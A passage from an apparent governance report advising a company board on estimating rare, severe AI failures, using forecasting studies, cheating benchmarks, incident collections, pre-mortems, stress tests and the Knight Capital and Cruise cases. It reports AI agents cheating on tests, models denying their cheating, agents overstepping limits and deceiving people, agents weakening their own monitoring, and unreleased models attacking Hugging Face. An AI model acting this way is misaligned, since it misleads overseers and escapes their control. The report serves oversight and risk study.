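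Kim and colleagues searched for the inputs that cause most failures, then sampled those more heavily and corrected for the oversampling. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) splits a rare event into stages of increasing severity. If 10% of prompts reach the first stage, 10% of those reach the second and 10% of those reach the third, the severe event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and researchers can estimate this without waiting for the event to occur in ordinary sampling. The method doesn't require access to a model's inner workings, so a customer could use it, but the paper studied only excessively long or repetitive answers.

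Williams and colleagues made their tests realistic in the most direct way, by taking the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and having an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast the model's behavior after release, then compared those forecasts with what the released model did.

| Work | Range tested | Error | Main limit for a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | From 100–1,000 queries to as many as 90,000 for the riskiest query | Within a factor of ten in 72% of forecasts | Real queries must resemble test queries |
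| Angell and colleagues | Chances of about 1 in 10,000, from 500 samples | Close to estimates that used 10 to 20 times as many samples | Needs access to the model's internals; tested on small models and single replies |
| Kim and colleagues | Failure rates of about 0.1% to 0.01% | About 1% of the estimated rate | Tested on maths problems with known answers |
| Eshra and colleagues | 12 models, with as few as 200 evaluations | Depends heavily on the choice of prompts | Artificial prompts, so the results are not rates for real use |
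| Williams and colleagues | 20 kinds of misbehaviour, down to about 0.003% of replies | Usually within a factor of 2 to 5; worst case 21 times too low | Leaves out business and coding products |

The worst forecast in the OpenAI study was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which is worrying for companies whose agents rely on tools. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They did better for behaviours that changed substantially, which are probably the ones a board most needs to hear about.

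A behaviour just below the study's limit of 0.003% could still occur in about 60 of the distributor's 2 million tasks each year. If one such task could empty the bank account, the distributor would need a cap as well as the forecast.

### What a cheating rate says about real work

A test can also find many failures and still be hard to interpret. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often AI agents cheat in 25 designed scenarios, scoring each agent by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

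These scores are useful for choosing between models. A company whose agent can alter records should probably want a good explanation before using a model that cheats in more than half of the scenarios. Smaller differences between models are less certain. According to Faisal, each scenario variant ran five times, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The average can also hide a problem confined to one scenario. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. If the one bad scenario resembled paying invoices, the first model would be a much worse choice for the distributor, so its board should ask for results by scenario.

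Gray Swan designs its scenarios to find out whether agents will cheat, while many real tasks may offer no opportunity to do so. The number of cheats depends on both the model and the share of tasks that offer an opportunity, so it would be a mistake to multiply 0.8% by 2 million tasks and expect 16,000 cheats a year. The table assumes that agents take real opportunities as often as they cheat in the scenarios.

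| Tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat | Cheats a year at 0.8% | Cheats a year at 62.8% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16,000 | 1,256,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 160 | 12,560 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 2 | About 126 |

The distributor can't tell from the score which row it is in. Its own staff would have to sample real tasks and look for weak checks an agent could exploit. They would also have to judge how much harm a cheat could do, since skipping a formatting check and deleting another team's files might both count as cheating.

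Other tests give very different rates. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of its capability tests. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. MIRI cites a set of programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The models also differ, so differences between the tests explain only part of the variation.

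Wording alone can have a large effect. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would measure its ability, and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as relying on its own thinking, it used the program in none of five. Five clean attempts still allow a rate of up to 45%, just as five clean years do. It is also debatable whether the first 20 attempts were cheating.

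Gray Swan's independence is also open to question. Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private tests to developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI's models ranked highest. A board relying on the ranking should know about this connection, though it doesn't mean the results are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes its data. The AISI results are a useful second opinion because they come from a government body.

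### Near misses and incident records

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Suppose the bank's cap stopped four runaway batches of payments at the distributor last year. The company lost nothing, so the treasurer can truthfully report no serious incident. Yet those four events say far more about the risk than the absence of a loss does, because the board can combine them with the reliability of the cap:

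Serious failures per year = near misses per year × chance that the last control fails

If the cap fails 1 time in 500, the company can expect about 0.008 serious failures a year, or one every 125 years. If the only evidence is that the cap worked in 60 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 5% by the rule of three, and serious failures could be as frequent as one every five years. The company can run another 1,000 tests of the cap within weeks, but it would have to wait decades for an equally informative record of clean years. The multiplication underestimates the risk if the same cause can defeat both controls, for example if an intruder who takes over the payment system can also raise the cap.

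Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't. They seemed to take the good outcome as a sign that the danger was smaller. A treasurer might similarly present the four blocked batches as proof that the cap works. The cap did work, but the batches are also a warning, because something tried to send the money four times.

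Near-miss reports are also incomplete, and the best measurements of this come from other fields. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen and colleagues (2011) looked for cases of patient harm at three American hospitals. Of the 393 cases they found using three methods, trained reviewers who searched patients' records found 354, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four. Companies may do better with AI because software keeps logs, but somebody has to read them. Asking the agents won't make the reports complete, since most of the models AISI asked about their cheating gave answers that admitted no wrongdoing, according to The Next Web.

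A board should worry if management reports no near misses from a busy system. If the number of reported near misses rises, internal audit can tell whether reporting has improved or controls have worsened. It can search a random sample of logs using the same method each quarter and compare the number of near misses it finds with the number staff reported.

Public collections of incidents give directors a wider view. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by the nonprofit evaluator METR, draws on METR's own tests and other sources. It includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and METR marks the cases that came closest to what an agent would need to keep running outside its developer's control. None involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or erasing evidence, although two of OpenAI's agents did weaken their monitoring in October. Directors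 can't calculate a failure rate from the collection, because METR doesn't list every cheating attempt from its tests and nobody has counted the uneventful tasks, but they can use it to find specific events to ask about.

A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 unverified incidents from users' public posts. A language model sorted them by type and severity and rated 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm.

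That percentage depends heavily on who reports which incidents. If users report 1 in 100 severe incidents but only 1 in 1,000 milder ones, because milder ones are less interesting, the true share of severe incidents would be about 0.3%. If companies instead keep severe incidents quiet, and only 1 in 1,000 becomes public compared with 1 in 100 milder ones, the true share would be about 26%. The same 3,607 reports are consistent with both cases, so a board shouldn't use the 3.4% to estimate how often a small incident turns into a large one.

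### Checking the experts

When there are too few records to estimate a risk, boards ask experts. Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risks such as nuclear accidents, first tests how well the experts judge uncertainty. Each expert answers a set of questions, often about ten, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about 90% of the time. The organiser then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that nobody can check.

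At the distributor, the test questions might include how many minutes staff took to halt payments in an unpublished drill, or how many of internal audit's false invoices got through last month. Suppose the treasurer gives 90% ranges for ten questions and only five contain the true answer. A well-calibrated person would do that badly only about 1 time in 600, so the treasurer's estimates should get little weight. This would be awkward to explain to the treasurer, but it is better than giving the most weight to whoever is most senior.

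The method has a reasonable record. Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. They weighted experts by their performance on some of the test questions, then checked the combined estimates on the rest. On a score that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges, these estimates beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since the equally weighted estimates were somewhat better calibrated. Cooke has an interest in the result, but the advantage is too consistent to be luck.

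It is much harder to show that the method works for rare severe failures. An expert may estimate drill times very well and have no idea whether a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance. To check estimates of rare events directly, a board would need about 300 separate forecasts of 1 in 1,000, all without an event, to rule out a true rate of 1 in 100. The distributor will never have that many. It can instead ask its experts about testable parts of the failure, such as how often a runaway batch starts, how often the cap fails and how long staff take to notice, and multiply the answers itself.

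## Looking for failures that no question names

The distributor's experts can estimate how often the payment cap fails only because somebody thought to ask about the cap. Any fixed list of questions covers only the failures its writers imagined, so a failure that nobody imagined has no owner, no rating and no drill. Many boards are trying to look further. In Corporate Board Member's *New Research*, 84% of more than 200 public company directors said their board had changed its approach to scenario planning in the past five years, but only about 12% described their meetings as mostly forward-looking.

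### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed badly and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, argued in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that people with doubts about a plan often keep quiet during planning, and that the exercise makes it safe for them to speak.

At the distributor, the risk officer might ask eight people to imagine that it is December 2027 and an AI system has bankrupted the company. Each person spends up to 20 minutes silently writing down possible reasons. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, so that nobody uses up the others' ideas, and the group proposes remedies. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, from EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, suggests including a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

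Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. They did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this finding is narrower than the claim advocates often base on it, which is that the method makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

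Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a flu lockdown. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. But confidence also recovered the most after a pre-mortem, once the students had proposed solutions. A board could therefore finish a pre-mortem reassured by untested solutions.

An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes, is more relevant to rare severe failures. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams that used a pre-mortem found more risks that expert judges considered both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The pre-mortem teams were also better at finding the severe surprises that people had missed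 in the real project on which the scenario was based. This is encouraging, but it comes from one scenario and about 20 teams.

EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. Each took about three hours, and they found an average of 32 risks. Of 425 risks that reached the projects' registers, 74% came from a pre-mortem and 26% from later reviews that used lists of topics, so reviewers using lists can find risks that a pre-mortem misses. The 425 can't include any risks that both methods missed.

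A board could roughly estimate how many risks a pre-mortem missed by having two teams do it separately. Suppose one team finds 30 risks, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's risks, so its 24 risks may be about 40% of all the risks, which would make the total about 60. Together the teams found 42, leaving about 18 that neither found. The true number missed is probably higher, because people in the same company tend to overlook the same things.

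People may identify risks without changing their plans. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams that each listed about 18 reasons for failure and nearly as many remedies. Game complexity was one of their main worries, yet few teams scaled back their designs. A committee that commissions a pre-mortem should ask at its next meeting what managers have stopped, delayed or changed because of it.

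### Working back from ruin

In a reverse stress test, a company starts with a loss that would ruin it and looks for every way that loss could happen, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a bad event and estimates the loss. British regulators have required banks to run reverse stress tests since 2010.

The distributor first works out how large a loss would ruin it. The board has been using $250 million, which is all of the company's equity. Suppose the finance team rereads the loan agreements and finds that lenders may cancel the company's credit if its equity falls below $150 million. A loss of just over $100 million could then ruin the distributor.

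For each agent that can pay money or commit the company to paying it, the team then asks what it would take for that agent to lose the company $100 million.

| Route to a $100 million loss | What it would take | What the team finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False payments under the $15 million cap | Seven days before anyone notices | The payment system produces the report that staff check each morning | Staff check the bank's own statement |
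| False payments after someone raises the cap | Four hours at $25 million an hour | An agent uses a treasury login that can raise the cap online | The bank waits 24 hours and phones the finance chief before raising it |
| Excess orders under the $5 million daily cap | About 19 weeks, at a 15% loss | Suppliers' bills would reveal the orders much sooner | None |
| Warehouse leases | Five ten-year leases at $2 million a year each | The leasing agent has an annual limit but no limit on a lease's length | A limit on the total commitment |

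The leases are the most interesting result. The leasing agent was already on the board's list of agents, but it looked harmless beside a system that could reach $300 million. Neither of the company's caps would have applied to the leases, since signing a lease moves no money that day and isn't an order for goods.

The test might take five people two days and produce a page like this one. It is less useful if managers pick a far-fetched disaster they can do nothing about, or stop after finding one way it could happen. A frontier developer that asks only what would bankrupt it could miss failures that mainly hurt other people, so its board should start the test from a level of public harm, such as the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53.

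### Hazard analysis and fault sequences

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for accidents that can happen even when no part is broken. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information they use. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could cause harm in four ways:

- Nobody gives the command when it is needed.
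- Somebody gives it when it is harmful.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The command to stop the distributor's ordering agent could fail even if the dashboard, the agent and the stop button all work as designed. The night manager might never give it, because the dashboard shows the same faulty stock figures the agent is using. The command might come too late, after suppliers' software has accepted the orders. Or a routine update might restart the agent too soon.

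An STPA study could take a trained analyst several weeks, with help from the engineers who know the system. The distributor should probably reserve it for the two or three systems that could cause the largest losses. The study can produce hundreds of scenarios without indicating which are likely, and the scenarios will leave out any agent missing from the diagram.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed largely for nuclear power, adds estimates of likelihood. It extends the near-miss calculation to a series of safeguards. With four runaway batches a year, a cap that fails 1 time in 500 and an overnight alarm that fails 1 time in 10, the distributor can expect 4 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 0.0008 serious failures a year, or one every 1,250 years.

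Suppose one runaway batch in 100 comes from an intruder who can both raise the cap and silence the alarm. That route alone would cause 4 × 1/100 = 0.04 serious failures a year, or one every 25 years, which is 50 times the first estimate. This calculation is easy once somebody has thought of the intruder.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to find such routes. Analysts work through a classification of an AI system's features, including its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on. They trace how each feature could lead to harm, working both forward from the system and backward from the harm, and record the reasoning behind every estimate. A director could then ask which estimate has the weakest support. The classification is much broader than a board's questions, but it is still a list that people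 wrote, and experts still have to supply many of the estimates.

### A tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary incident as the organiser gives them new information. It tests whether anyone could act on a warning in time. In *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, Brown (2026) warns that many boards expect an AI incident to look like a cyberattack and may rehearse for the wrong event. A cyberattack usually involves an intruder who must be removed, but an AI system can do harm using permissions the company gave it.

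At the distributor, the participants would be the committee chair, one other director, the chief executive, the treasurer, the risk officer and the company's lawyer, plus someone from the AI supplier if possible. An outsider would run the exercise and internal audit would keep the record.

| Time in the scenario | New information | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9 p.m. | The bank has refused a batch of payments that exceeded the cap. The payment system reports no fault. | Does anyone tell the committee chair tonight? |
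| Friday, 11 p.m. | The supplier changed its model on Thursday, and two other customers have seen odd payments. | Should the company stop every agent that uses this model? |
| Saturday, 8 a.m. | $11 million has gone to unfamiliar accounts, and a reporter is asking about it. | Whom should the company tell before the facts are clear? |
| Sunday, 4 p.m. | The treasurer wants to restart the system because staff can't pay 900 suppliers by hand on Monday. | Who may approve a restart, and on what evidence? |

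The first decision may be the hardest because nothing has clearly gone wrong yet. Brown recommends written thresholds for escalating AI incidents so that staff don't overlook ambiguous failures. If participants spend ten minutes debating whether a refused batch counts as an incident, the distributor needs a clearer threshold.

Internal audit records when each person learned each fact, who made each decision, what evidence they had, and which documents nobody could find. According to Brown, after a real incident a board will have to answer the question "Why was this system allowed to act this way?", so the organiser should ask someone to produce the approval that gave the system its authority.

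The exercise takes an afternoon, plus perhaps a week of preparation. It can easily become too comfortable because everyone who matters is already in the room. The organiser could make one part real by phoning the chair without warning on a Friday night and timing the reply.

### Channels that don't depend on management

Internal audit can look for problems without waiting for a question. The committee could reserve 15 days of the annual audit plan for work that nobody requested, such as reading randomly chosen records of what agents did. If a problem occurs in 1% of all records, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, even if no one has described the problem before. The auditor still has to recognise it, which OpenAI's staff didn't do when they saw agents exchanging messages.

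Employees often know about problems before auditors do. In its 2024 study of 1,921 workplace frauds, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips exposed 43% of them, about three times as many as internal audit did. More than half of the tips came from employees. AI failures differ from fraud, but people who work with a system every day are also likely to notice its odd behaviour first. In one of Klein's examples, a team member on a military software project said nothing until the pre-mortem, then revealed that the programs would not run efficiently on laptops in the field.

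The distributor could let employees, contractors and suppliers report AI concerns to an outside firm, anonymously if they wish. The firm would send every report to both the committee chair and the risk officer. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have a similar channel, though directors need only receive reports quarterly. Once a year, internal audit could submit a fictional concern and measure how long it takes to reach the chair.

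A channel may receive no reports because nobody has a concern, nobody knows about it, or people are afraid to use it. An anonymous survey could help a board tell which. The channel also takes some of managers' time, because many reports will be mistaken or about ordinary workplace disputes.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Outside assessors used to examine most frontier models only when they were nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Pre-release tests also miss risks that depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Embedded assessors work inside the company with access to its systems and staff, so they have some chance of finding a problem they hadn't planned to look for.

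Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it was giving a six-member team from the evaluator METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and share their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

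In its first assessment under such access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

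Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and no payment. That is roughly half a year of one person's work, which seems enough to answer one question carefully, in this case how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, but far too little to search a whole company for unexpected failures.

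METR also examined a self-assessment that Anthropic had published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in the public report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. A director who read only the public version would probably not have realised how close the estimate was to 2.

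OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them as pilots.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
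| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

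Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly how its access was limited. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

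The restriction on internal models is especially important for rare severe failures, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it couldn't tell the public. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete, unredacted findings, and that Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee. Any board with embedded assessors should insist on both terms, since the board may be the only body outside management that sees the full evidence.

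Critics doubt that these arrangements are much of a check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of that pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

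The last objection seems the strongest. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. For now, embedded assessors are more useful for informing directors than for restraining the company. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such assessors, including their funding, access and independence. Government support might make them harder to remove.

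The distributor could ask its AI supplier for an outside assessment, since a company its size will never have a METR team in its offices. Desai mentions a new offering that combines SOC 2, a common audit of a supplier's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The directors should check what the assessment left out before they read its conclusion.

### Limiting damage without knowing the cause

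All these searches will miss something, so a board also needs safeguards against causes of failure that nobody has found. The bank's $15 million cap stops a runaway batch whether it comes from a software fault, a thief or an agent pursuing its own aim. Similarly, denying an agent permission to sign leases prevents it from signing a bad one, however strangely it behaves.

Releasing a system in stages limits the damage while staff learn how it behaves. A new payment agent could handle 1% of payments, or about $30,000 a day, for a month, then 10%, and then all of them. This would reveal many early faults but could miss one that appears only at the end of the financial year. Frontier developers can also start with a small group of vetted users, though they can't recall a model once anyone can download it.

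A tested shutdown means turning the system off on a normal working day and doing its work without it. The distributor might find that its staff can pay only 60 suppliers a day by hand, which is much better to learn in a test than during an emergency. It could also keep $20 million at a second bank, in an account that no AI system can reach, to cover nearly a week of payments. If the interest rate on borrowing that money is 3 percentage points higher than the rate the deposit earns, the reserve costs $600,000 a year.

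Insurance can pay for some of the remaining losses, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, US insurers that use standard policy wording from the data company Verisk have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. It is written for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors from lawsuits. These exclusions are optional for insurers, so two companies with otherwise similar policies may have very different protection. Some insurers also sell separate cover for AI errors.

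The distributor could have a gap in its coverage even without an AI exclusion. General liability insurance mostly covers injury to other people and damage to their property, and crime insurance generally requires a theft. If the company's own agent used valid permissions to pay the wrong accounts by mistake, neither policy may apply. The board could ask its broker to answer in writing, "Which policy would pay, and how much, if our agent sent $15 million to the wrong accounts with no intruder involved?" It should ask again at every renewal, since the insurer could add an exclusion without anyone mentioning it.

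### The cost of limits, and how they erode

Limits cost money every year, while the losses they prevent may never happen. The distributor's cap might hold up a legitimate $18 million payment twice a year and annoy an important supplier each time. After several years without an incident, a treasurer who asks for a higher cap will be able to cite a recent delay, but nobody will be able to cite a loss that the cap prevented.

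A series of increases can make the limit ineffective even if each request is reasonable. If the board raised the $15 million cap by 20% a year, it would reach $21.6 million after two years, more than the board has said any single fault may cost, and about $37 million after five.

One reply is that years without an incident are poor evidence for loosening a limit. The board can therefore require anyone who wants a higher limit to state the new largest possible loss and to support the request with drills instead of the past record. It can also approve single exceptions that expire the next day. The $18 million payment could then go through after a phone call from the bank, and the limit would return to $15 million the next morning. If the board set the limit as a share of equity, it would rise as the company grew, but not in response to pressure from the treasurer.

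These rules make erosion slower and easier to notice, but the limits can still block good business. If a limit does so regularly, it may be too low, and the board should be willing to change it. The problem is harder for frontier developers, because a company that delays a model can lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. A legal limit that applied to every developer would reduce this pressure.

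## Testing the questions against past failures

The distributor will probably never have a ruinous failure, so its audit committee could ask its questions for decades without learning whether they would reveal one. It can learn sooner from companies that have had such a failure. Investigators have documented a few failures of automated systems in enough detail to show what managers knew on a particular day. A board can use these records to work out how managers would have answered its questions before the failure.

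### How to replay a failure

1. Write down the questions before reading about the case, and don't change them afterwards.
2. Choose dates on which a board might have asked them, such as the last regular meeting before the failure and the days after it.
3. Establish from documents of the time what managers knew on each date, and what they would have discovered by producing the evidence each question requires.
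4. Write the answer that an honest manager would have given.
5. Judge the answer against the three conditions for capture, which the tables below call coverage, knowledge (including honest reporting) and time to act.

The fourth step is especially prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Someone who knows that a technician missed a server will notice every old document about servers and will probably mention them in the answer. The manager at the time had no reason to pick those documents out of hundreds. It helps to give the documents, with the names removed, to someone who doesn't know the outcome, though this is hard with a famous case.

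Testing the questions only on past disasters also hides false alarms. Suppose 90% of the companies that fail in the following year give a worrying answer to a question, and so do 40% of those that don't fail. If 10 companies in 1,000 fail, 9 of them will have given a worrying answer, along with 396 of the other 990. A company that gave one would have only about a 2% chance of failing that year. A board that studied only the ten failures would miss the 396 false alarms, so it should also test the questions on similar companies that had no disaster.

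Counting false alarms takes care because a company that avoided disaster may have been lucky. If a distributor has no cap on its payments and gets through the year, a worrying answer about its payments was still correct. It seems better to call an answer a false alarm only if following it up would have revealed no real weakness. The disruption caused by following up matters too. Hundreds of unnecessary one-day checks might be acceptable to prevent nine bankruptcies, but hundreds of unnecessary shutdowns probably wouldn't be.

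The same seven questions can be tested on two companies, the brokerage Knight Capital and the robotaxi operator Cruise. Four are common board questions about compliance, human oversight, past incidents and response plans. The other three ask for evidence about the largest possible harm, recent changes and the latest drill. The test slightly favors these three, since most people who write questions about automated systems have heard of Knight.

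### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software flooded the market with mistaken orders for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. Knight settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to old software called Power Peg, which filled a customer's order by sending many smaller orders to the market. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares already traded but did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

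In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The server the technician had missed then turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

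| Question | Likely answer in June 2012 | Captures the failure? | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do our controls comply with the rules? | Yes. The chief executive signed a certificate in March | No | Knowledge |
| Does a person oversee the system? | Yes. Staff watch the company's positions on a screen | No | Coverage |
| What serious incidents have we had, and what did we change? | A loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, followed by three fixes | Partly | Coverage |
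| Do we have an incident response plan? | Probably yes, because Knight had a disaster recovery checklist | No | Knowledge |
| What is the most harm the system could do before someone stopped it? | No automatic limit exists, if the answer requires a test | Yes | None |
| What has changed since the last test, and who has repeated it? | Nothing relevant, because the new code arrived in late July | No | Time |
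| In our last drill, who took charge, and how long did it take to stop the system? | Probably that nobody had rehearsed stopping it | Yes, for the response | None |

The answer about compliance would have been sincere. Eight senior employees had signed statements supporting the chief executive's certificate, and the SEC found that all of them believed Knight was following the rule. They relied on reviews that had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that each one worked, which can't reveal a missing control. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

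The question about the largest harm works only if the manager has to produce evidence. Knight's mistaken trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, so a manager might honestly have given that figure as the largest possible harm. But the system kept trading after the account passed its limit, and Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times the limit. A test that pushed a simulated account past $2 million would have shown within minutes that the limit didn't stop trading.

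The question about past incidents would have come close to catching Knight's failure. In October 2011 Knight had mistakenly used test data to quote prices in live trading. Its fixes covered only that system, and the SEC criticised the company for not asking more broadly what would stop mistaken orders from any system. A director could have asked, "Which of our other systems could send mistaken orders?" and compared their controls with the better ones Knight already had. One of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies that lost too much, and other groups had written procedures for installing code, but the system that failed had neither.

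A board could hardly have learned about the missed server in time, because the technician's mistake was at most five days old. The 97 emails gave 89 minutes' warning, which was enough for an employee with authority to stop the system but far too little for a committee to act. Knight's poor response was much more predictable. The firm had no procedures to guide staff through a serious malfunction, so they searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

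If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. Asking about the drill might have saved roughly $400 million, even if no one on the board had heard of Power Peg.

### Cruise, October 2023

General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After an accident on 2 October 2023, the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of both companies. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator, along with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

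The accident began when a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise car struck her at about 19 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

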